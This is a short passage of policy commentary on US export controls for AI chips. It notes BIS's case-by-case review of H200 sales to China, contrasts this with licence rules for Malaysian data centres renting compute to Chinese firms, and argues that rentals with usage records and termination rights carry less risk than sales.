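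The administration has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell some accelerators to China case by case, including the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. Morgan Lewis reports that sellers must require Chinese buyers to screen their own remote users. Under this policy, a Chinese company may seek to buy chips as powerful as those that a Malaysian data centre now needs a licence to rent to it. Renting arguably carries less risk, since an operator can cut off a tenant in minutes but nobody can take back a chip once it is in China. BIS could approve rentals more readily than sales if the licences required usage records and a right to end the service.
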